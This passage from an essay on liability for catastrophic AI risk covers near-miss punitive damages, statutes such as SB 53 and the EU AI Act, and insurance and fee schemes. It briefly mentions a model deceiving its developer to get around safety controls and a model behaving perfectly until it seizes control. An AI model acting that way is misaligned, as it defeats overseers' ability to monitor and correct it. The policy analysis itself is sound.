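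He then described an openly random punishment. A man who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death must draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and he dies if he draws a short one. Lewis changed this lottery step by step, claiming that no step made any real difference to its justice:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
2. The official announces the result at once.
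3. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that a conviction always costs something.
4. A re-enactment of the crime, with a stand-in victim, replaces the straws.
5. The original crime replaces the re-enactment, so the offender loses if his victim dies.

The law already treats Dee and Dum as in the last version. Lewis concluded that existing practice is a "disguised form of penal lottery", and that it is as just or unjust as an open one.

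Lewis could not decide whether an open penal lottery would be just. Its defender can argue that everyone faces the same odds, and that we accept lotteries as equal treatment when a burden cannot be divided. Its critic can answer that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, yet the lottery leaves one dead and another alive. Lewis thought the defender had the better argument but suspected the critic was right.

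Near-miss damages are also a lottery, which a company loses if its worker has the accident. Both companies face the same odds. Ordinary liability for a gas release is like Lewis's last version, since a company that kills a town owes damages for those deaths. Lewis saw an advantage in that version because the court never has to measure the risk. But ordinary liability works badly for disasters of this size because the losing company cannot pay. Weil substitutes a lottery whose loser can pay, but the jury then has to estimate the odds of the release.

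Companies can spread their losses in ways that Dee cannot. An investor who owned 1% of each company would lose $2 million in punitive damages whichever company had the accident, though the unlucky one's employees might still lose their jobs.

Luck also matters less to a company with many customers. If the maker sold its system to 20 plants and the accidents were independent, it would expect about ten injuries, and its chance of owing nothing would be roughly one in a million. Luck matters more when accidents are rare. If each system had only a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a worker, one company in a hundred would owe $10 billion and the rest would owe nothing.

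Insurance could even out the luck that remains. In *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, Baker (2008) pointed out that American drivers almost never pay damages from their own pockets, and that lucky careless drivers help to pay for the unlucky ones through their premiums. He wrote that this removes luck completely only if the insurance covers the whole liability and its price depends on how dangerously people behave, not on whether they have had an accident. If both companies insured against the $200 million award, each would pay a premium of about $100 million. But many states do not let companies insure against punitive damages, because they want the wrongdoer to feel the punishment. That reason is much weaker if the payment is a price for taking a risk.

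### A penalty without blame

Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that punitive damages would have to be available without malice or recklessness to give developers enough reason to be careful.

An example from his AXRP interview helps explain why. A company has a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. Its expected gain is $50 billion, but the expected harm from an extinction risk of that size is $80 billion. The company would want to take this bet even though the world should refuse it. If the company had taken every known precaution, it would probably not be reckless at those odds, so it would not be punished under the fault rule.

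Calandrillo (2012) similarly found no justifiable economic basis for requiring morally reprehensible conduct for punitive damages in general. But Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, wrote that the Supreme Court had all but rejected economic deterrence in favour of retribution, though she thought states still had some freedom to choose their own goals. Under a retributive theory, such as the one Markel developed in *Retributive Damages*, a company that did nothing wrong deserves no punishment, even if punishing it would do good.

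An obvious objection to Weil is that a payment without blame is a tax. He partly accepts this, and told AXRP that liability could work as a "misalignment tax" on developers whose systems do not do what people want. Calling it a tax answers the complaint about blame, since a petrol tax does not condemn drivers. But it revives the complaint about luck, because a government that taxed dangerous control systems would charge both companies, regardless of whose worker was at lunch.

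Weil would wait for a system to fail because the failure helps a court judge how dangerous the system was. This may make it practical to collect only from the unlucky company, but it does not show that the unlucky company owes more, so he still needs something like Lewis's lottery to justify the difference.

Tort law sometimes makes blameless people pay. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, defended strict liability as fairer than negligence because it charges accidents to the activities that regularly produce them, instead of to the individuals who happen to cause them. But he was defending compensation, and noted that strict liability is harder to justify as criminal punishment. His footnote cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a legal penalty for selling contaminated milk even when the seller was not at fault. Few people would object if the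 dairy had to compensate customers who fell ill. A charge for the danger to the town is harder to classify as punishment or compensation, because it need not condemn the maker and does not repay anyone for a loss.

The maker may also ask how it could have known what it would owe. Weil's answer, as for due process, is to announce the liability in advance. Without an announcement, the first company to lose would pay for a decision it made under the old rules, and a charge it did not expect could not have made it more careful. Lewis's defence of the lottery also depends on notice, since it rests partly on criminals knowing what they are risking when they choose to commit the crime.

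Even if the formula were announced, the maker would not know how much it would owe, because reasonable estimates of the chance of a release might still differ a thousandfold. Its complaint about this is weaker than it looks, because it knew more about the system than anyone and sold it without narrowing the range. It would have a much stronger complaint if two juries heard the same evidence and chose estimates at opposite ends of that range.

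### Paying for one danger three times

Suppose the accident, which had a 1 in 2 chance of happening, injures three workers instead of one. Each loses $2 million and sues separately. If every jury treats its plaintiff as the only possible plaintiff, each will award $200 million, and the maker will owe $600 million. Its expected payment before start-up is then $300 million, three times the expected harm to the town.

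Weil's formula avoids this if every jury divides by the same total. The expected compensation for all three workers is half of $6 million, or $3 million, so each receives

$100 million × ($2 million / $3 million) ≈ $67 million.

The three awards add up to $200 million, and the maker's expected payment is $100 million again.

One court hearing all three claims could do this easily. Separate juries would have to agree on the expected harm to the town and the total expected compensation, but the third jury ordinarily doesn't have to accept the first jury's figures. If the lawsuits were in different states, one court might adopt Weil's formula while another let its jury punish the maker in the usual way. The maker could tell the later juries what it had already paid, but this would reveal that other juries had found its conduct bad enough to punish.

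Georgia's punitive damages statute has a blunter rule for cases about defective products, allowing only one award against a defendant for the same act or omission, however many people sue. If courts combined this rule with Weil's formula, the first worker would collect his $67 million, the other two would get no punitive damages, and the maker would expect to pay only a third of what it should. A Georgia court could avoid this by giving the first worker the full $200 million. But the rule applies only in Georgia's courts, so a worker injured elsewhere might still bring another claim.

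Several companies may have contributed to the danger from a single AI system. Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, another adapts for a particular task and a third sells. Weil replied that the victim could potentially sue all three. In most states, he said, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, but no more than that in total, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. But courts usually assess punitive damages against each defendant separately, so a jury that charged each company for the whole danger would count it three times.

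If the maker learned of the accident and left the system running, it would be making a new decision to endanger the town, and with better information. A second charge would then be for that decision rather than a repetition of the first, and the maker could hardly object to paying it.

### Who should get the money?

The worker's injury cost him $2 million, and the $200 million is for a danger he mostly did not face. A colleague two feet away was in the same danger and gets nothing. Baker thought philosophers had paid too much attention to luck among careless drivers and too little to luck among their victims. Near-miss damages would make the victims' luck far more extreme.

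Deterrence does not depend on who receives the money. But somebody has to bring the lawsuit, and proving the likelihood of a gas release would require expensive experts. A worker who could keep none of the punitive damages would have little reason to hire them. That justifies giving him some of the money, though probably not $200 million.

Lawyers who want defendants to pay the full cost of their conduct have often accepted the plaintiff's windfall as a necessary consequence. Sharkey instead proposed treating the part of an award that reflects harm to other people as "societal damages", a separate kind of compensation that should benefit society rather than the plaintiff. Her proposal fits the other smokers in *Williams*, who had real losses that a fund could help to repay, better than it fits the town's residents, who lost nothing because the gas stayed in the tank.

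Several states already divide punitive awards between the plaintiff and the state, usually for simpler reasons. In product liability cases, Georgia takes 75% of the award, less a proportionate share of the costs of the lawsuit, including reasonable lawyers' fees. Ignoring those costs, the worker would keep $50 million of his $200 million.

Splitting the award with the state gives both sides a reason to settle. If the worker and the maker expect a $200 million verdict, any settlement between $50 million and $200 million leaves both better off, as long as the state takes no share of it. If they settle halfway, at $125 million, the maker pays $75 million less than the verdict. Its expected payment falls from $100 million to $62.5 million, well below the expected harm.

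Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Unlike Georgia's treasury, the fund would spend the money on reducing the kind of danger the defendant had created, which seems the closest thing to repaying people who were endangered but not hurt. The fund would need careful rules about who could receive grants. The organisations best able to estimate the risk from an AI system are often the ones that do safety research, and an expert whose employer hoped for a grant would have a reason to estimate high.

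## What could legislation do that courts cannot?

Weil proposed near-miss damages as something a court could adopt, but he doesn't want to wait for a court to do so. He wrote that his case for liability "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law". Developers become more careful when they expect to pay, and a statute can create that expectation before anyone gets hurt. Legislators can also charge developers for risk in advance, without a lawsuit. They cannot change what the Constitution allows, and so far their AI laws charge very little for risk that has not caused harm.

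### What a statute can change

The rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness is mostly state law, so a state legislature can drop it for AI cases. It can also publish the formula and the threshold for uninsurable harm, which gives developers notice. It can send all claims about one system to a single court, so that several juries don't award punitive damages for the same danger, and it can divide those damages between the plaintiff and a safety fund.

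Legislators can also let companies insure against punitive damages, which many states forbid them to do. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by employees of a Japanese insurer, suggested that insurers might one day cover liability from near misses.

A statute can impose liability even when no one was hurt, for example because the worker at risk was at lunch. After *TransUnion*, Congress cannot let unharmed residents collect damages in federal court, but a state can let them sue in its own courts or have its attorney general sue instead.

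Without a fault requirement, however, a developer that could not pay for a disaster would lose the incentive to take care that negligence gives it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer choosing between two releases, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, a developer that either disaster would bankrupt would choose the more profitable release. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address this problem, so a legislature that adopted strict liability without them could make matters worse.

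### What the Constitution still limits

If a statute told juries to award punitive damages by Weil's formula, courts would still apply *BMW*'s three tests and the ban in *Philip Morris v. Williams*. The first test, reprehensibility, would favor a careful developer.

A statutory penalty might fare better than punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has reviewed such penalties more leniently. *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919) concerned an Arkansas law that let overcharged passengers collect a penalty of $50 to $300. Two sisters who were each overcharged 66 cents won $75 each, about 114 times the overcharge. The Court upheld the awards and wrote that a legislature may fit the penalty to "the public wrong rather than the private injury".

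That is very close to what the worker needs. A state could let anyone injured by a dangerous system collect a penalty based on the danger to the public. The case is old and the sums were tiny, but in 2012 a federal appeal court relied on it to uphold $222,000 in statutory damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. The court declined to apply the *BMW* tests.

Still, a court might treat a $200 million penalty calculated by a jury as punitive damages. The statute would be safer if it fixed most of the sum in advance, for example with a table of penalties for different levels of danger.

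If the state sues or takes a share of the damages, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines may also apply. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, partly because he had done little harm. A developer whose system endangered a city without hurting anyone would cite that case, although endangering a city is much more serious than failing to declare cash.

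### What AI laws charge for danger

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, came closest to penalising a near miss. It would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a violation that caused harm or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The attorney general could also have sought punitive damages, but only under California's ordinary rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud.

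The main laws that did pass charge less for danger or approach it indirectly:

| Law | What can lead to a penalty without harm | Maximum | Does the sum rise with the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A violation that imminently threatens public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | The maximum rises with the size of the model |
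| California's SB 53 | Missing or false safety disclosures, unreported incidents, or breaking the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Only as far as the violation is more severe |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Breaking similar duties to disclose and report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The maximum rises with repetition |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaking the Act's duties, including the duty to reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can, because regulators consider gravity, but the maximum depends on turnover |

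Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power would have risked a first penalty of up to $10 million. The maximum would have been the same for a harmless model and a very dangerous one that cost the same to train. In his veto message, the governor objected that the bill applied only to large and expensive models, regardless of how risky their use was.

SB 53 requires developers to report some near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the penalty is for failing to report, so a developer that reports the episode honestly and follows its own published framework owes nothing for the danger itself. The New York legislature first passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which later amendments cut to $1 million and $3 million.

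Only the European law could produce a charge close to Weil's. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But the Act has no formula for converting a risk into a sum, and a start-up with a very dangerous model could be fined at most €15 million.

The best-known bills on AI liability from 2025 deal with harm that has happened. Senators Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue under federal law over defective AI systems. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's law, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published enough about their models. Neither bill includes Weil's charge for unrealised risk, and nor do the Rhode Island and New York bills he helped to draft.

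### A cheap penalty as a defence

These small penalties could also help developers under *BMW*'s third test, which compares a punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. A developer facing a $200 million award in California would point out that the award was 200 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

The plaintiff could reply that SB 53 punishes poor disclosure, which is different from endangering a city. That seems right to me in ordinary language, but a judge who already thought the award too high could easily use the statute to justify cutting it.

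A legislature could prevent this by setting a separate penalty for creating the danger, large enough to support the award.

### Paying before anything goes wrong

Trout thinks lawsuits are the wrong way to price unrealised risk. Trout doubts that the awards Weil proposes would be constitutional or give developers a clear signal, and argues that courts would estimate risks inconsistently and ignore much of the available information. Developers might also find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

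He proposes a compulsory government programme instead. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the uninsurable losses. An agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

Developers have a reason to give low estimates. Trout would therefore use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks experts for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. It pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of the experts choose 1 in 1,000, but on average they predicted that 20% would, those who chose it earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so answering honestly is the best strategy as long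 as most of the others are honest too.

Trout would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, ensure that most respondents were independent, and fine anyone who colluded. These measures might well produce honest answers, but the experts could all be honest and still be wrong.

Another weakness of the fee is that it might not reward careful developers. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If the survey asked only about size, developers of equally large models would pay the same however careful they were. For the fee to reward a safeguard, the survey would have to ask how much that safeguard reduced the risk.

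The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with several backers. In the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would be public money. If a single developer gave $4 million, the project would receive no public money.

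Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had made a similar proposal for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens in *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016). They wanted to add the expected cost of an accidental pandemic to the price of the research, using either an official risk assessment or compulsory liability insurance. The laboratory would pay this cost whether or not a pathogen ever escaped. A funder would then compare a project's scientific value with its full cost, and might choose a safer experiment that answered the same question.

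### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory private insurance would also charge developers early, including those that underestimate the danger of their models. Under Weil's proposed requirement, a developer could not deploy its model unless it convinced an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital. This would bring in a decision-maker more cautious than the developer. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worried that the companies keenest to release models would be the ones that most underestimated the danger.

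But they also noted that insurers usually cap their payouts and might refuse to cover unprecedented disasters at all. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for premiums of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. The market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million.

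Trout proposes requiring a handful of leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurance company that it owned alone. Either the developers would form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would force existing insurers to pool their money. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the article.

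The $2 billion policy would do little for the town, because it would pay at most a fiftieth of the loss from a gas release. Even if the maker had this policy on top of its existing $10 billion, its expected payment for a release would be only $12 million, so it would still leave out the $20 million safeguard. The insurer could require the safeguard as a condition of cover, but with expected claims of only $2 million, it would have little financial reason to do so.

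Commentators disagree about whether the market needs this much help. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that worries about insuring AI liability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover it without mentioning AI, and they expected specialised cover to grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is much more pessimistic. Both could be right, since insurers may be willing to cover a chatbot's bad advice but not a pandemic.

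Wider liability can also make insurance wasteful. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover of their own. If an AI system injures someone whose health insurer would have paid the $50,000 hospital bill, strict liability adds a second policy to cover the same bill, and consumers pay for both. Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could outweigh the safety benefit. His objection applies to the strict liability that Weil wants for ordinary injuries, but much less to a charge for the danger to the town, which no resident's health insurance would cover.

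Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme for some kinds of AI that resembles workers' compensation. Injured people would receive fixed benefits from an agency and could not bring state tort claims for harms the scheme covered. That might suit most victims, but it would leave no lawsuit in which a jury could award punitive damages for a near miss.

### The nuclear bargain

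The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring a catastrophe. Nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and after a very large accident they all contribute to a common fund. In return, the law limits what they owe.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this for AI. Developers alone would be liable for harm from events that caused a catastrophe or "easily could have caused" one. Their liability would be capped and would not require proof of fault. A near miss could therefore bring an event under these rules, but the developer would still pay only for the harm that happened.

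Price-Anderson similarly covers liability for a precautionary evacuation, in which officials move people away from an imminent radioactive danger before any accident has occurred. Like the European pacemaker ruling, it covers the cost of responding to the danger but not the danger itself.

The Act restricts punitive damages too. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not rule out a $10 million punitive award against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker. Four years later, Congress barred punitive damages where the federal government has agreed to cover the defendant's liability. Punishing a company makes little sense when taxpayers pay the damages, and the same problem would arise if a government insurer like Trout's also had to pay near-miss damages.

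Weil thinks Price-Anderson is a bad model for AI. We know how to make nuclear plants safe, so regulators can write rules to address the risk above the liability limit. Nobody can yet write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst disasters. But his insurance requirement would also leave losses uncovered wherever private insurance ran out.

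### Tort law first or second?

van der Merwe and colleagues thought tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation arrived, and then support it. If forced to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Cases take years and mostly settle, injured people may not discover that an AI system was involved, and no damages award can exceed what the company has.

Weil agreed that existing tort law deters very large harms too little, but he thought near-miss damages could fix that, so he relied mainly on liability. Regulators can require known safety practices, but they are badly placed to make companies discover new ones. A company that expects to pay for the remaining risk has a reason to keep looking. He still saw a place for direct regulation where liability cannot reach. For example, if one company publishes a model and its rivals race to catch up, no court will hold the first company responsible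 for the accidents that follow.

Ramakrishnan has since become more pessimistic about relying on tort law. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the United States should base its regulation of AI on tort law, because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and that liability alone was "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence for the people who will sue it, and a developer already facing ruinous damages may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

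The first problem is especially serious for near-miss damages, which depend on what the company knew or should have known. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could add damages, payable to the plaintiff or the government, when a developer that injures someone has failed to look for such harm or to employ independent investigators. A court could impose these without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. He doubts this would be enough, and wants independent inspectors with legal powers to check developers before anything goes wrong.

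### Does charging early avoid the estimate?

If the maker had to pay the $100 million before switching on the control system, and the safeguard reduced the charge to zero, the maker would install the safeguard. The charge would be the same whether or not the worker was at lunch, and a fence around the machinery would not reduce it. The maker would also have to pay the charge for a model that behaved perfectly until it seized control, provided that somebody had recognised the danger.

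But somebody would still have to estimate the $100 million, and if the official estimate were a hundred times too low, the maker would still leave the safeguard out. Estimates can differ by far more than that. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that certain flu experiments would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of work in a laboratory. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did such experiments, thought they would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

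Weil argues against his critics that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and with less evidence than a jury would have. That is true, but a regulator may need only a much rougher estimate. Ordering the maker to install a $20 million safeguard against a $100 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of a release is above 1 in 5,000. The regulator doesn't have to know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, although under Weil's formula that difference changes the worker's award from $200 million to $2 billion.

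Insurers have a better reason than most people to estimate the risk of an accident accurately, because they lose money when they set it too low. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

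The same article shows where this fails. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge because they had not imagined an attack on that scale. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An insurer also has no reason to estimate losses above its policy limit, which are the losses Weil's formula is meant to address.

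Charging a fee before any harm occurs makes the risk estimate easier to correct. A government could publish one figure for each system and revise it every year, while a jury decides once and the next jury starts again. The government could also raise the fee after a near miss without waiting for an injured person to sue, using the same evidence that Weil would give to a jury.
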